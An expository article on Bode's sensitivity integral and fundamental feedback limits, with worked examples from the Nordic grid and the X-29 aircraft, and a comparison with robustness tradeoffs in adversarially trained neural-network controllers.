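# Bode's sensitivity integral and the robustness limits of learned controllers

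## Feedback loops, sensitivity and four sources of a tradeoff

Feedback control means measuring what a physical system does and using the measurement to decide how to act on it. Thermostats, autopilots and turbine governors all work this way. Feedback reduces the effect of unforeseen disturbances, but it usually amplifies others. Bode's sensitivity integral, a theorem from Hendrik Bode's 1945 book on feedback amplifiers, determines how much a loop must amplify some disturbances if it suppresses others, under conditions that most real hardware meets. More recently, engineers have trained neural networks as controllers, and researchers often report that these networks perform worse once training has made them robust. These tradeoffs sound alike, but finding out whether they have the same cause requires definitions from both control theory and machine learning.

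### A power grid as a feedback loop

The alternating current in the Nordic power grid runs at 50 Hz, and stays there only while generation matches consumption. When generation falls short, the spinning generators supply the difference from their kinetic energy and slow down. In *Dynamic Virtual Power Plant Design for Fast Frequency Reserves*, Björk, Johansson and Dörfler (2021) modelled the sudden loss of a cable that brings 1,400 MW from Germany into Norway. In control terms, the grid is the plant (the physical system under control), its frequency is the output and the lost 1,400 MW is the disturbance. Sensors measure the frequency with some error, and controllers compare the reading with the target and call up reserve power.

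Consumption in the model falls by itself as the frequency falls, by 400 MW per hertz. Without a controller, a loss of 1,400 MW would therefore lower the frequency by 3.5 Hz before supply and demand balanced again. The target controller of Björk and colleagues adds 3,100 MW of reserve per hertz in the long run, so the same loss lowers the frequency by only 1,400/3,500 = 0.4 Hz. A still stronger controller would reduce this drop further, but reserve power that arrives late can push the grid after the swing has turned.

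Engineers describe timing with the frequency response. If a sine wave enters a linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different amplitude and a shift in time. The frequency response records both changes as one complex number per frequency. Frequency here means how fast a disturbance swings, not the grid's 50 Hz. The loop transfer function L is the plant's response multiplied by the controller's, so it gives the change in a signal after one trip around the loop.

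Suppose the output would move by y₀ without feedback, and the sensor adds an error n. The controller then responds to y + n, and its correction subtracts L(y + n) from the output:

y = y₀ − L(y + n), so y = S·y₀ − T·n, with S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

The control theorist Åström explains in *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) that feedback reduces disturbances at frequencies where the magnitude of the sensitivity function S is below 1 and amplifies them where it is above 1. The complementary sensitivity T gives the output's response to sensor error, up to sign. S and T are fractions with the same denominator, and their numerators add up to it, so S + T = 1 at every frequency, for any plant and any linear controller.

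In the grid's steady state, L is 3,100/400 = 7.75, which makes S 0.11 and T 0.89. The controller therefore removes 89% of a lasting disturbance, and for the same reason it lowers the true frequency by 0.089 Hz when a meter reads 0.1 Hz too high. Chen's *2 principles of feedback design* describes this conflict in terms of the loop gain L, which must be far above 1 to suppress disturbances and far below 1 to suppress sensor noise. S and T are complex numbers that add up to 1, so their magnitudes add up to at least 1. They cannot both be smaller than one half at any frequency, but they can both be large. The values below follow from the controller of Björk and colleagues in their low-inertia case, where the rotating machines store 110 gigawatt-seconds of energy and the reserves act without any lag of their own.

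| Time for one swing of the disturbance | Size of S | Size of T |
|---|---|---|
| Constant disturbance | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 2 minutes | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 14 seconds | 1.3 | 0.59 |
| 1 second | 1.0 | below 0.01 |

At 14 seconds the loop makes matters about 30% worse than no control at all.

### Unstable poles, right-half-plane zeros and delay

Some plants are harder to control than this grid, which settles if left alone. A stick balanced on a fingertip, for example, has an unstable pole, the rate at which its deviation from equilibrium grows without control. The controller has to act faster than the deviation grows.

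Hydropower, which supplies nearly all of the Nordic frequency reserve, has a different defect, which is that its power first changes in the wrong direction. When a governor opens the gate to let more water through, the pressure over the turbine falls before the heavy column of water accelerates, so the power dips before it rises. In the linear model of Björk and colleagues, an instantaneous gate movement causes an initial change in the wrong direction that is twice the size of the eventual change. The lag of the gate's servo makes the dip smaller. In mathematical terms, this behaviour corresponds to a right-half-plane zero. In other plants, such a zero means that the sensor doesn't detect a growing motion. With a delay, the controller acts on old information, and the faster the swing, the more out of date that information is.

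Right-half-plane zeros and delays limit how fast feedback can usefully act, while unstable poles set a minimum speed. Åström warns that a plant with both an unstable pole and a right-half-plane zero can be very difficult or even impossible to control robustly. Hardware and modelling also set an upper limit on speed. The usable bandwidth is the range of frequencies over which they allow feedback to act reliably.

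Unlike its poles, a plant's zeros depend on where its sensors and actuators are placed. In simulations by Björk and colleagues, hydropower alone missed the grid operators' requirements in the low-inertia case, but hydropower and wind turbines together met them. The improvement came from changing the plant rather than from finding a better controller for the original one.

### Three kinds of robustness, and how to measure them

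"Robust" can refer to disturbances, sensor error or model error, and a controller may handle one well and another badly. S governs the response to disturbances and T the response to sensor error. Model error is a difference between the real plant and the designer's model, and it can make the loop unstable. Åström gives a sufficient condition for the loop to stay stable, which is that the error is itself a stable system and the relative error in the plant's response is smaller than 1/|T| at every frequency. A designer who trusts the model only for slow motions must therefore make T small for fast ones.

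Stability margins measure how much the loop's gain, phase or delay can change before the loop becomes unstable. If L equals −1, the denominator 1 + L is zero and the response is unbounded. The shortest distance from L to −1 is one divided by the peak of S, so a lower peak guarantees larger margins. For the grid controller above, whose peak is 1.3, Åström's formulas guarantee that the gain can more than quadruple, or the phase lag increase by about 45 degrees, before the loop becomes unstable.

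Two other measures each summarize a controller in one number. The H2 cost is the average squared error under random disturbances. The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification over all frequencies, which is also the worst-case gain in energy from disturbance to error, so the peak of S is its H-infinity norm. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes both goals as long-run averages of a squared signal that combines the plant's state with the control effort. The disturbance is random noise for the H2 goal, while for the H-infinity goal an adversary picks it, within a limit on its average power. The paper also studies a mixture, in which random noise and an adversary act together.

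### Policies and adversarial training

A policy is a learned controller, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) trained policies for the kind of task that the Nordic reserves perform. At each node of a simulated grid, a small network receives the local frequency deviation and sets the power that batteries or solar inverters deliver. The cost is the largest frequency deviation within a time window plus a multiple of the average squared control power. Each training step simulates the grid, computes the cost and changes the networks' weights slightly in the direction that lowers the cost. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) writes this task as minimizing J(θ), where θ is the weights and J is the cost.

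Nothing in this loop guarantees stability. Cui and colleagues warn that a policy can produce reasonable trajectories in training and still destabilize the grid in testing. They restricted the networks so that the output always rises with the frequency deviation and is zero when the deviation is zero, and proved that this guarantees stability in their grid model for a large region of starting states.

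Reinforcement learning usually uses rewards instead of costs. Standard training maximizes the return, which is the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. Adversarial training adds an opponent. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which the opponent replaces the state that the policy observes with a nearby one but leaves the true state unchanged. The opponent looks for the replacement that lowers the return most, and the policy trains for the highest return under that attack.

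An attack on a policy's observations resembles what control engineers call sensor error, except that an opponent computing its perturbation from the current state adds a feedback path, which ordinary sensor noise does not. Other attacks alter the plant's dynamics and resemble model error. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two families separately. It also notes that too strong an attack can make the task unsolvable, leaving the policy nothing to learn from, while too weak an attack produces no useful robustness.

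The learning literature uses "accuracy" for a score without a perturbation and "robustness" for a score with one. For image classifiers, clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when an attacker may change each image slightly. For policies, Li and colleagues distinguish the natural return, without attack, from the robust return, under attack. They reserve "robustness" for the relative drop between the two, which can mislead. A policy whose return falls from 1,000 to 950 counts as more robust than one whose return falls from 5,000 to 3,000, even though the second is the better choice if an attack is expected.

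### Where a reported tradeoff can come from

If a controller's ordinary performance falls when an experimenter makes it more robust, the cause may be a plant limit, which is a bound that every controller in a stated class must obey. Only a proof can establish such a limit, because failed designs don't rule out an untried one that would succeed. For example, Björk and colleagues studied two hydro units whose zeros lie at 1 and 0.5 radians per second. They proved that if each unit's response has one such zero and each unit raises its output in the long run, the combined response has a right-half-plane zero somewhere between the two. No choice of governors within that class can therefore reproduce the ideal response.

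The limit depends on the stated class of controllers. A formula in the same paper's appendix shows that the two units could match the ideal response exactly if the faster one raised its output to three times the required reserve while the slower one cut its own by twice that reserve. No grid operator would want this controller, but it acts on the same plant and lies outside the class that the proof covers. In the paper's example, adding a battery of at least 5.5 MW and 17 kWh also removes the problem. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the battery changes the plant.

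The fall may instead reflect a choice between two goals. A designer can achieve either one alone, but past a certain point can improve one only by giving up some of the other. The controllers at that point form the frontier. To show a frontier, a researcher has to find the best possible controller for each weighting of the goals. Lee and colleagues did so for linear plants with a fully measured state, and derived upper and lower bounds on the extra average cost of the optimal robust controller when no adversary appears. A plot of trained policies in which one goal worsens as the other improves is much weaker evidence, because every policy may fall short of the frontier.

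Limited data is another possible cause of the tradeoff. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The paper then constructs a problem in which the best predictor has both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy, and shows that the tradeoff still appears with few examples but disappears with additional unlabeled ones. A gap that closes as data accumulate is good evidence for this cause. So is a lower bound on the error of every method limited to a given amount of data, and *Fundamental Limitations of Data-Driven Control* (2026) derives such bounds for controllers.

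Finally, training may have missed a better policy that exists for the same plant and the same information. The most direct proof of such a training shortfall is to produce the better policy. Li and colleagues make a theoretical case for this kind of shortfall. If the perturbations never change which action is best, standard and adversarial training share the same optimal policy, yet in their experiments adversarial training settled on policies with lower natural returns. They attribute this to the opponent, which creates many points in the search space where small changes to the weights no longer help.

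*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart differently labelled images lie. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set differed by 0.212, while a typical attack moves an image by 0.031 on the same scale. If classes lie at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is always right, and remains right after any change of size r or less. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict on such images. But building this classifier requires knowing where each whole class lies, and a finite training sample does not provide that information. The proof therefore leaves open whether the lower accuracy of robust networks is due to scarce data or to poor training.

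These causes can also occur together. *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* (2022) proves that linear plants that are hard to control or observe also give noisy estimates of the direction in which a policy should change. On such a plant, even the optimal controller performs poorly, and a trained policy will probably perform worse. If theory supplies the optimal controller for the same plant and sensors, one can attribute that controller's poor performance to the plant and the gap between it and the trained policy to data or training.

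## Bode's integral and the waterbed effect in the X-29 aircraft

The Nordic grid controller reduces slow disturbances and amplifies those with a period of about 14 seconds. A different controller could move that amplification to other frequencies, or make it milder and spread it over a wider range. For most loops, Bode's integral determines the total log sensitivity across all frequencies. This constraint holds for every linear controller that stabilizes the plant, so it can show that a limit comes from the plant.

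### The theorem and its proof

Imagine a graph of ln|S| against frequency in radians per second. The curve lies below zero where feedback reduces disturbances and above zero where it amplifies them, and Bode's integral is the net area under it. L is usually a ratio of two polynomials. Its poles are the points where the denominator vanishes, and its zeros are the points where the numerator does. If L has at least two more poles than zeros, and the closed loop is stable, then

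∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π · Σ Re(pₖ),

where the pₖ are the unstable poles of L, and the real part Re(pₖ) is the rate at which each one makes a deviation grow. Without unstable poles, the area above zero equals the area below. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another. An unstable pole at 2 rad/s adds 2π to the area above zero. Stein (2003) points out that unstable poles in the controller count as well, so an unstable controller makes matters worse.

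Bode's result covered stable amplifiers, and Freudenberg and Looze extended it to unstable plants in the 1980s. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, prove the extended version by treating S as a function of a complex variable s, with the frequencies jω along the vertical axis. They integrate ln S up this axis and back along a semicircle of large radius R through the right half-plane. By Cauchy's theorem, the integral around a closed path is zero if the function has no singularity inside.

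The vertical axis contributes 2j times the area in the theorem, because |S| is the same at ω and −ω while the phases cancel. On the semicircle, ln S is close to −L. If L has two more poles than zeros, it shrinks as 1/R² while the arc's length grows only as R, so this contribution vanishes as R grows. At an unstable pole pₖ, L is infinite and S is zero, so ln S is singular and the path must go around a cut from the axis to the pole. The cut is Re(pₖ) long and ln S differs by 2πj between its two sides, so the detour contributes −2πj·Re(pₖ). The contributions sum to zero, and dividing by 2j gives the theorem.

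If L has only one more pole than zeros, it behaves like K/s at high frequencies, where K is the limit of sL(s). The semicircle then contributes a fixed amount however large it is, and the formula becomes

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π · Σ Re(pₖ) − (π/2)·K.

A positive K lets the reduction outweigh the amplification. For L = K/(s + 1), |S| is below 1 at every frequency and the area is −πK/2. (Seron and colleagues use this example but print the area as −K, omitting the factor of π/2 in their own formula.) In *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) find an area of −π/2 for L = (s + 1)/s². Even in this case, the loop amplifies every disturbance faster than 1 rad/s, by up to 15%. They also show that K equals the amount by which feedback lowers the sum of the loop's poles. Feedback therefore provides the extra reduction only if it makes the system as a whole faster.

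Real hardware rarely has this advantage. Motors, for example, commonly take torque as input and produce position, as Chen notes in *Essentials of Control Systems*. Integrating torque twice gives position, so the response falls with the square of frequency. A delay in the loop also removes the K term. Seron and colleagues prove that if L is a ratio of polynomials with at least one more pole than zeros, multiplied by a delay, the area is again π · Σ Re(pₖ), however short the delay is.

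The theorem is useful as a design limit only if the plant and controller have no pole-zero cancellations in the right half-plane. Åström gives the example of a plant 1/(s − 1) with a controller (s − 1)/s, which cancels the unstable pole. Their product is 1/s, and |S| never exceeds 1. But a disturbance at the plant's input reaches the output through s/((s + 1)(s − 1)), which still contains the unstable pole, so the output grows without limit.

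### Why a finite usable bandwidth forces a peak

Bode's integral fixes the net area under ln|S| but does not by itself determine the peak of |S|. Suppose that a stable plant needs |S| to be at most 0.1 up to 2 rad/s. The area below zero is then at least 2·ln 10 = 4.6. A loop could balance this minimum area by amplifying disturbances by only 1% over a band about 460 rad/s wide. In theory, a wider band could make the amplification arbitrarily small.

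Stein explains why this fails in practice. To hold |S| at 1.01, L has to follow a circle of radius 0.99 around the point −1. Where the loop gain is small, this means keeping the gain at about 0.01 and the phase close to half a turn across the whole band, so a small L is not enough. Physical systems do not follow a model that closely at high frequencies, because of unmodelled motions, digital electronics, power limits and nonlinearities. Stein calls the highest frequency at which L can stay close to its design the "available bandwidth", which is the usable bandwidth defined above. It depends on the hardware and is the same for every controller. Beyond it, a designer can only count on the loop gain falling fast enough to keep |S| close to 1.

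The amplification therefore has to fit below the usable bandwidth Ω. If |S| is at most α up to a frequency ω₁, and equals 1 beyond Ω, its peak M satisfies

(Ω − ω₁) · ln M ≥ ω₁ · ln(1/α) + π · Σ Re(pₖ).

With α = 0.1, ω₁ = 2 rad/s and Ω = 20 rad/s, a stable plant gives ln M ≥ 4.6/18, so the peak M is at least 1.29. An unstable pole at 2 rad/s adds 6.3 to the numerator and raises the minimum peak to 1.83. The table extends the example to stricter requirements.

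| Tenfold reduction up to | Lowest peak, stable plant | Lowest peak, unstable pole at 2 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 5 rad/s | 2.15 | 3.28 |
| 10 rad/s | 10 | 18.7 |

These figures depend on |S| being exactly 1 beyond 20 rad/s. Seron and colleagues derive a version that lets |S| differ from 1 there. If the loop gain is at most 0.1 at 20 rad/s and falls with the square of frequency from there, the area beyond 20 rad/s is at most 3. The guaranteed peaks for the first row then drop to 1.09 for the stable plant, which removes most of its penalty, and 1.55 for the unstable plant, which still has a large part of its penalty.

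Satellite engineers have used the same reasoning to improve pointing. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compare five versions of a controller for a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite by changing speed. Increasing the bandwidth from half to one and a half times its nominal value raised the peak of S from 1.34 to 3.29 and cut the phase margin from 61 to 26 degrees. With a mixture of slow and fast disturbances, the slowest controller let the least disturbance through, although it reduced slow disturbances the least.

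The solar observatory SORCE, which NASA launched in 2003, followed this pattern in orbit. Its engineers had first set the bandwidth as high as they could while keeping a gain margin of 8 decibels and a phase margin of 45 degrees. Ruth and colleagues found that the remaining pointing error came from noise in the star trackers, at frequencies where |S| exceeded 1. Halving the bandwidth made the pointing much better. Bode's integral is probably only part of the explanation, since sensor noise reaches the output through T, and a lower bandwidth reduces T at these frequencies too.

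### Zeros and unstable poles together

A right-half-plane zero makes a peak unavoidable even if the usable bandwidth is unlimited. The values of S and T at a complex number s describe the response to a signal of the form e^(st). At a zero z of the plant, L(z) = 0, so S(z) = 1 and T(z) = 0. Chen illustrates this with the plant (s − 2)/(s + 1)². An input that grows as e^(2t) produces an output that decays, so it cannot counter a disturbance that grows at the same rate. At an unstable pole p, L is infinite, so S(p) = 0 and T(p) = 1. These interpolation constraints hold for every linear controller that stabilizes the plant without cancelling the zero or the pole.

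The constraints give a bound on the peak when combined with the maximum modulus principle, which states that a stable function reaches its largest magnitude over the right half-plane on the vertical axis. A zero alone therefore gives a peak of at least 1. For a plant that also has an unstable pole, Chen divides S by (s − p)/(s + p). This factor has magnitude 1 at every frequency, so the division leaves the peak unchanged, and it removes the zero of S at p. At z, the quotient equals (z + p)/(z − p), and hence

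peak of S ≥ |z + p| / |z − p|.

The sensitivity peak is at least 1.67 if the zero z is four times as fast as the unstable pole p, at least 3 if it is twice as fast, and at least 21 if it is 1.1 times as fast. *Multivariable Robust Control* (Schuster, 2025) uses z > 4p as a rule of thumb for acceptable control. Moving a sensor can lower these bounds, but changing the linear controller cannot.

A zero also limits how widely a loop can spread its amplification. For a single real zero z, Schuster gives the weighted integral, also known as the Poisson integral:

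∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| · 2z/(z² + ω²) dω = π · Σ ln|(z + pₖ)/(z − pₖ)|.

The weight is nearly constant at frequencies well below z and falls quickly above it. It integrates to π over all frequencies, with half of that below z. Amplification far above z therefore contributes little to the integral, so slight amplification spread over an unlimited frequency range can no longer offset reductions in sensitivity elsewhere. The formula requires no condition on how fast L falls with frequency.

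Seron and colleagues turn the integral into a bound on the peak of |S|. If the plant is stable and |S| is at most α up to ω₁, the peak is at least (1/α) raised to the power Θ/(π − Θ), where Θ = 2·arctan(ω₁/z) is the weight of that band in the integral. Reducing |S| tenfold up to half the frequency of the zero forces a peak of at least 2.6, and reducing it tenfold up to the frequency of the zero forces a peak of at least 10. Unstable poles raise these lower bounds.

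A similar weighted integral holds for T at each unstable pole, and right-half-plane zeros and delay increase its total. The two integrals quantify the conflict between speeds described earlier. Reducing S at frequencies near and above that of a zero forces a large increase in S elsewhere, whereas an unstable pole prevents T from being small at all frequencies up to and around its own. If the pole and the zero are close together, the designer cannot satisfy both constraints at any frequency.

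### Sampled controllers

Most modern controllers, including neural networks, run on computers that read the sensors at fixed intervals. Signals above the Nyquist frequency, which is half the sampling rate, produce the same samples as slower signals. The controller can therefore spread amplification only over frequencies up to that limit.

In discrete time, a pole is unstable if its magnitude exceeds 1, since a deviation multiplies by that amount at each step. With frequency measured in radians per sample, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) state in their discrete-time companion paper that

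(1/2π) · ∫₋π^π ln|S(e^(jω))| dω = Σ ln|pₖ|.

The left side is the average of ln|S|, so the geometric mean of |S| over all frequencies equals the product of the magnitudes of the unstable poles. The paper's example, a magnetic levitation system, has one unstable pole, of magnitude 1.22, so every linear controller for it amplifies disturbances by a geometric mean of 22%. A controller that reduces slow disturbances must amplify faster ones by more than 22% on average.

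Chen generalizes this by subtracting ln|1 + γ| from the right side, where γ is the part of L that acts within the same sample. In a computer-controlled loop γ is normally zero, because the output cannot react to a measurement before the computer has acted on it. The loop then no longer needs two excess poles. Chen's intuition is that the computer holds each command constant until the next sample, which already weakens the loop at high frequencies.

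The continuous and discrete results agree on how an unstable pole affects sensitivity. When the computer samples every h seconds, an unstable continuous-time pole p becomes e^(ph) in discrete time, and the Nyquist frequency is Ω_N = π/h. The geometric mean of |S| is then exp(πp/Ω_N). For a plant with no performance requirement, the continuous formula gives the same minimum peak if the Nyquist frequency replaces the usable bandwidth. Faster sampling lowers this minimum until another part of the hardware becomes the limit.

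### The X-29

In 1989, Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell who also taught at MIT, gave the first Bode lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society. It appeared in print in 2003 as *Respect the Unstable*. One of its examples was the X-29, an experimental Grumman aircraft with forward-swept wings and a large canard, a control surface ahead of the wing. This layout reduces weight and drag, but it puts the centre of lift ahead of the centre of gravity. If the nose rises slightly, the air pushes it up further, so a computer has to correct the motion continuously. Honeywell supplied the control hardware and software, and several teams worked on the control laws.

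Military specifications commonly require a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain margin of 6 decibels (a factor of two). The X-29 teams could not reach the required phase margin. Stein recalled that they argued for years about what one team or another was doing wrong. In his view, a short calculation with Bode's integral would have shown from the start that the aircraft was "almost too unstable to be reasonably controlled against military specs".

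Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, reconstructs this calculation. Stein took an unstable pole at 6 rad/s, good performance up to 3 rad/s and a usable bandwidth of 40 rad/s. He let |S| rise in proportion to frequency until it reached its peak M at 3 rad/s, stay at M until 40 rad/s, and equal 1 beyond. Substituting this shape into the theorem gives

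M = exp[(π·p + ω₁)/Ω] = exp[(18.8 + 3)/40] = 1.73.

Any other curve that meets the same performance requirement and stays at 1 beyond 40 rad/s has a peak at least as high, because lowering the curve in one place raises it elsewhere. Even with no performance requirement, when the controller only has to keep the aircraft stable, the minimum peak is 1.60, so the instability accounts for most of the peak.

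A peak of 1.73 guarantees a phase margin of at least 34 degrees. Guaranteeing 45 degrees would require a peak of at most 1.31. A loop with a higher peak can still have a large phase margin, because the peak of S depends on how close L comes to −1 at any frequency, whereas the phase margin measures only the angle between L and −1 at the frequency where |L| is 1. Grauer therefore describes a margin of 45 degrees as possible but not guaranteed when the peak is above 1.31.

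Åström reaches a stronger conclusion with a different argument. He models the aircraft with an unstable pole at 6 rad/s and a right-half-plane zero at 26 rad/s, so the peak of S is at least (26 + 6)/(26 − 6) = 1.6. He infers from this that the phase margin is at most 36 degrees, which would make 45 degrees impossible. This inference reverses an inequality he states correctly earlier in the same lecture, that a peak of 1.6 implies a phase margin of at least 36 degrees.

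Data from the aircraft's controllers confirm that the inference does not always hold. Grauer programmed six published linear models of the X-29, three for its digital flight control system and three for the analog backup, and computed their margins.

| Speed and control system | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak of S | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, digital | 1.51 | 1.3 | 49° |
| Mach 0.26, analog | 1.52 | 1.3 | 46° |
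| Mach 0.70, digital | 2.86 | 1.8 | 45° |
| Mach 0.70, analog | 3.05 | 1.7 | 39° |
| Mach 0.90, digital | 5.12 | 2.7 | 35° |
| Mach 0.90, analog | 5.18 | 2.0 | 35° |

At Mach 0.70, the digital controller has a peak of 1.8 and a phase margin of 45 degrees. If Åström's inequality held, the phase margin could be at most 32 degrees. The table nevertheless supports Stein's general point, because the peak rises and the phase margin falls as the aircraft becomes more unstable. At Mach 0.90, both control systems miss the required phase margin by about 10 degrees.

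The book by Seron and colleagues gives a better argument for an upper limit on the phase margin and credits it to an earlier paper by Åström. The argument uses the same pole and zero but adds up phase lags. The pole and zero together cause at least 103 degrees of lag at the frequency where |L| is 1, and this lag is smallest when that frequency is √(6·26) = 12.5 rad/s. Bode also found that a loop gain that falls steadily with frequency adds lag in proportion to how steeply it falls. The calculation allows 45 degrees for this, which corresponds to a gain that falls with the square root of frequency. The total is 148 degrees, or 147 in the book's rounding, which leaves a phase margin of 33 degrees.

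This bound depends on the assumed steepness. A margin of 45 degrees would be possible if the loop gain fell only as about the −0.36 power of frequency around 12.5 rad/s. Such a slow fall is hard to combine with a usable bandwidth of 40 rad/s, because the gain would still be about two thirds at 40 rad/s. It would then have to drop steeply, which would add lag at lower frequencies too. A phase margin of 45 degrees therefore looks very unlikely for this model, but the calculation does not rule out every linear controller.

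Grauer also questions the usable bandwidth of 40 rad/s, on which Stein's peak depends exponentially. Stein attributed this bandwidth limit mainly to airframe bending. In NASA documents, the first bending motions occur at about 70 rad/s, and the filters that suppress them in the linear models start at 68 rad/s. Stein also mentioned the flight computer, which ran at 80 Hz. Because it alternated between pitch and the sideways motions, each control law ran at 40 Hz, for a Nyquist frequency of 126 rad/s. If that were the only limit on bandwidth, the unstable pole alone would force a peak of just 1.16.

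With a usable bandwidth of 70 rad/s, Stein's formula gives a peak of 1.37 and a guaranteed phase margin of 43 degrees. At 82 rad/s, the guaranteed margin would reach 45 degrees. A modest change in the hardware estimate therefore determines whether the aircraft seems to miss its requirement by a wide margin or nearly meets it. The actual controllers at Mach 0.90 did worse than either estimate, with peaks of 2.0 and 2.7. Part of that gap may come from the idealized shape of S, since no real loop can hold |S| flat and then drop it to 1 at once.

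For the X-29, the theorem proves that the plant limits how low the peak of S can be, given the unstable pole and the usable bandwidth. Nobody has proved a comparable limit on the phase margin without assuming the shape of the loop. Several teams using different methods all fell short of 45 degrees, which is good evidence, but not proof, that it was out of reach. The programme had to relax the requirement. NASA has since had to do the same for the X-59, a quiet supersonic aircraft whose pitching motion is also unstable.

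### Fractional controllers and delay-based observers

Fractional controllers fall outside the theorem because they use powers of s that are not whole numbers, such as the square root of s, so L is not a ratio of polynomials. Their loop gain can fall as 1/ω^1.5, which is between the rates for one and two excess poles. The contour proof still works with a small change. If L falls as 1/ω^a, the contribution of the large semicircle varies as R^(1−a). This vanishes as R grows if a is above 1, and the area is again π · Σ Re(pₖ). The loop gain therefore only needs to fall faster than 1/ω, instead of having two excess poles, and a fractional controller that meets this condition does not lower the total.

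Fractional-order control can change where the amplification occurs. When the loop gain falls as 1/ω^a with a between 1 and 2, |S| stays slightly above 1 over a long tail at high frequencies, and this tail takes up some of the area that would otherwise raise the peak. For a given small loop gain at the edge of the usable bandwidth, the tail can hold at most about 57% more area than that of a loop falling as 1/ω². Even this benefit requires the hardware to keep the right phase beyond the usable bandwidth, where by definition the designer cannot rely on it. If a is below 1, the area is minus infinity and the waterbed effect disappears, but only because the controller acts strongly at arbitrarily high frequencies. A computer can only approximate a fractional power by a ratio of polynomials in discrete time, to which the discrete integral applies in full.

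A second type uses a delay deliberately. A disturbance observer compares the plant's measured output with a model's prediction, estimates the disturbance from the difference, and subtracts that estimate from the control signal. If the disturbance repeats every τ seconds, as vibration from a rotating machine does, the estimate from one cycle ago is still correct. In the simplest ideal case, S = 1 − e^(−sτ), which Schuster derives as the best possible response for a plant with a delay of τ. The magnitude of S is 2·|sin(ωτ/2)|. It is zero for a constant disturbance and at every multiple of the repetition frequency.

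Between these multiples, |S| rises to 2. The loop reduces disturbances at one third of all frequencies and amplifies them at the other two thirds, and the average of ln|S| is exactly zero. A gentler version has S = (1 − e^(−sτ))/(1 − b·e^(−sτ)), with b between 0 and 1. Its peak is 2/(1 + b), so b = 0.9 lowers the peak to 1.05, but the loop then reduces disturbances at only a tenth of all frequencies, in narrow bands around the multiples. At the tenth multiple, an error of 0.5% in the assumed period is enough that the loop no longer reduces the disturbance.

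Here the controller contains the delay, so L has infinitely many poles on the vertical axis and violates the theorem's condition that L be a ratio of polynomials. On a computer, however, the delay is a whole number of samples, and L becomes a ratio of polynomials in discrete time. All its poles have magnitude 1, so they add nothing to the discrete integral, and the average of ln|S| remains zero for every b. The observer is useful because it puts the amplification at frequencies where a periodic disturbance has little energy. Disturbances that do not repeat with that period, such as wind gusts or random sensor noise, still contain those frequencies.

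## Limits that hold for any causal controller, including a neural network

The proof of Bode's integral uses the sensitivity function S, which exists only if the plant and the controller are linear and do not change over time. A neural network is not linear, so its correction need not double when a gust doubles in strength, and a sine wave at its input generally produces a mixture of frequencies at its output. The theorem therefore does not apply to a neural network controller, which leaves open whether a good enough network could avoid the waterbed effect.

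Every policy is causal, meaning that its command at any moment depends only on what the sensors have measured up to then. Since the early 2000s, control theorists have used information theory to derive limits from causality and stability alone. These limits also cover controllers that have memory, act at random or keep learning while they operate. In *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, Fang and Zhu (2019) ask how well machine learning, such as deep reinforcement learning, can perform in the controller's place.

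### Entropy and mutual information

The differential entropy of a random quantity x with probability density p is

h(x) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx,

in bits. It is high when the density is spread out. Halving the spread of x lowers h by one bit, while adding a fixed number to x leaves h unchanged. A Gaussian quantity with variance σ² has h = ½ log₂(2πe·σ²), and no other distribution with the same variance has a higher entropy. Any quantity with entropy h therefore has a variance of at least 2^(2h)/(2πe).

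The conditional entropy h(x|y) is the average entropy that x still has once y is known. It never exceeds h(x), and the difference I(x; y) = h(x) − h(x|y) is the mutual information, the number of bits that y provides about x. The entropy rate of a signal is the limit, as k grows, of the entropy of its first k values divided by k. For a stationary signal, this equals the conditional entropy of the next value given all earlier ones, so it measures how unpredictable the signal is.

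### Feedback cannot lower the entropy rate

In a sampled loop, let z(k) be the controller's command at step k and d(k) the disturbance added to it, so the plant receives e(k) = z(k) + d(k). The plant's output responds to e(k) one step later at the earliest. The command z(k) can therefore depend on the initial state, earlier disturbances and any random numbers the controller draws, but not on d(k).

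Imagine an observer who has all this past information and knows the policy. For this observer z(k) is a fixed number, and adding it to d(k) does not change the entropy:

h(e(k) | past) = h(d(k) | past).

An observer who has seen only earlier values of e is at least as uncertain about e(k), so the entropy rate of e is at least that of d. *Three laws of feedback systems* (2014) states this as a law of feedback. Fang and Zhu's theorem uses the same argument and needs no model of the plant, which may be nonlinear. It assumes only that the loop has a delay of at least one step and that the disturbance is independent of the starting conditions.

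A controller can still reduce the error considerably when the disturbance is correlated over time. Suppose that d(k+1) = 0.9·d(k) + w(k), where w is white Gaussian noise (its values are independent of each other) with variance 1. The variance of d is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. If the plant is stable and the controller can determine e(k) from its output one step later, the controller can subtract its own command from e(k) to recover d(k), and send −0.9·d(k) as its next command. This leaves only w, so the variance of e falls to 1. The entropy bound is also 1, so no causal controller can do better. Fang and Zhu show that a controller can reach this bound only if e contains no information about earlier disturbances, because the controller could otherwise predict and subtract more of the disturbance.

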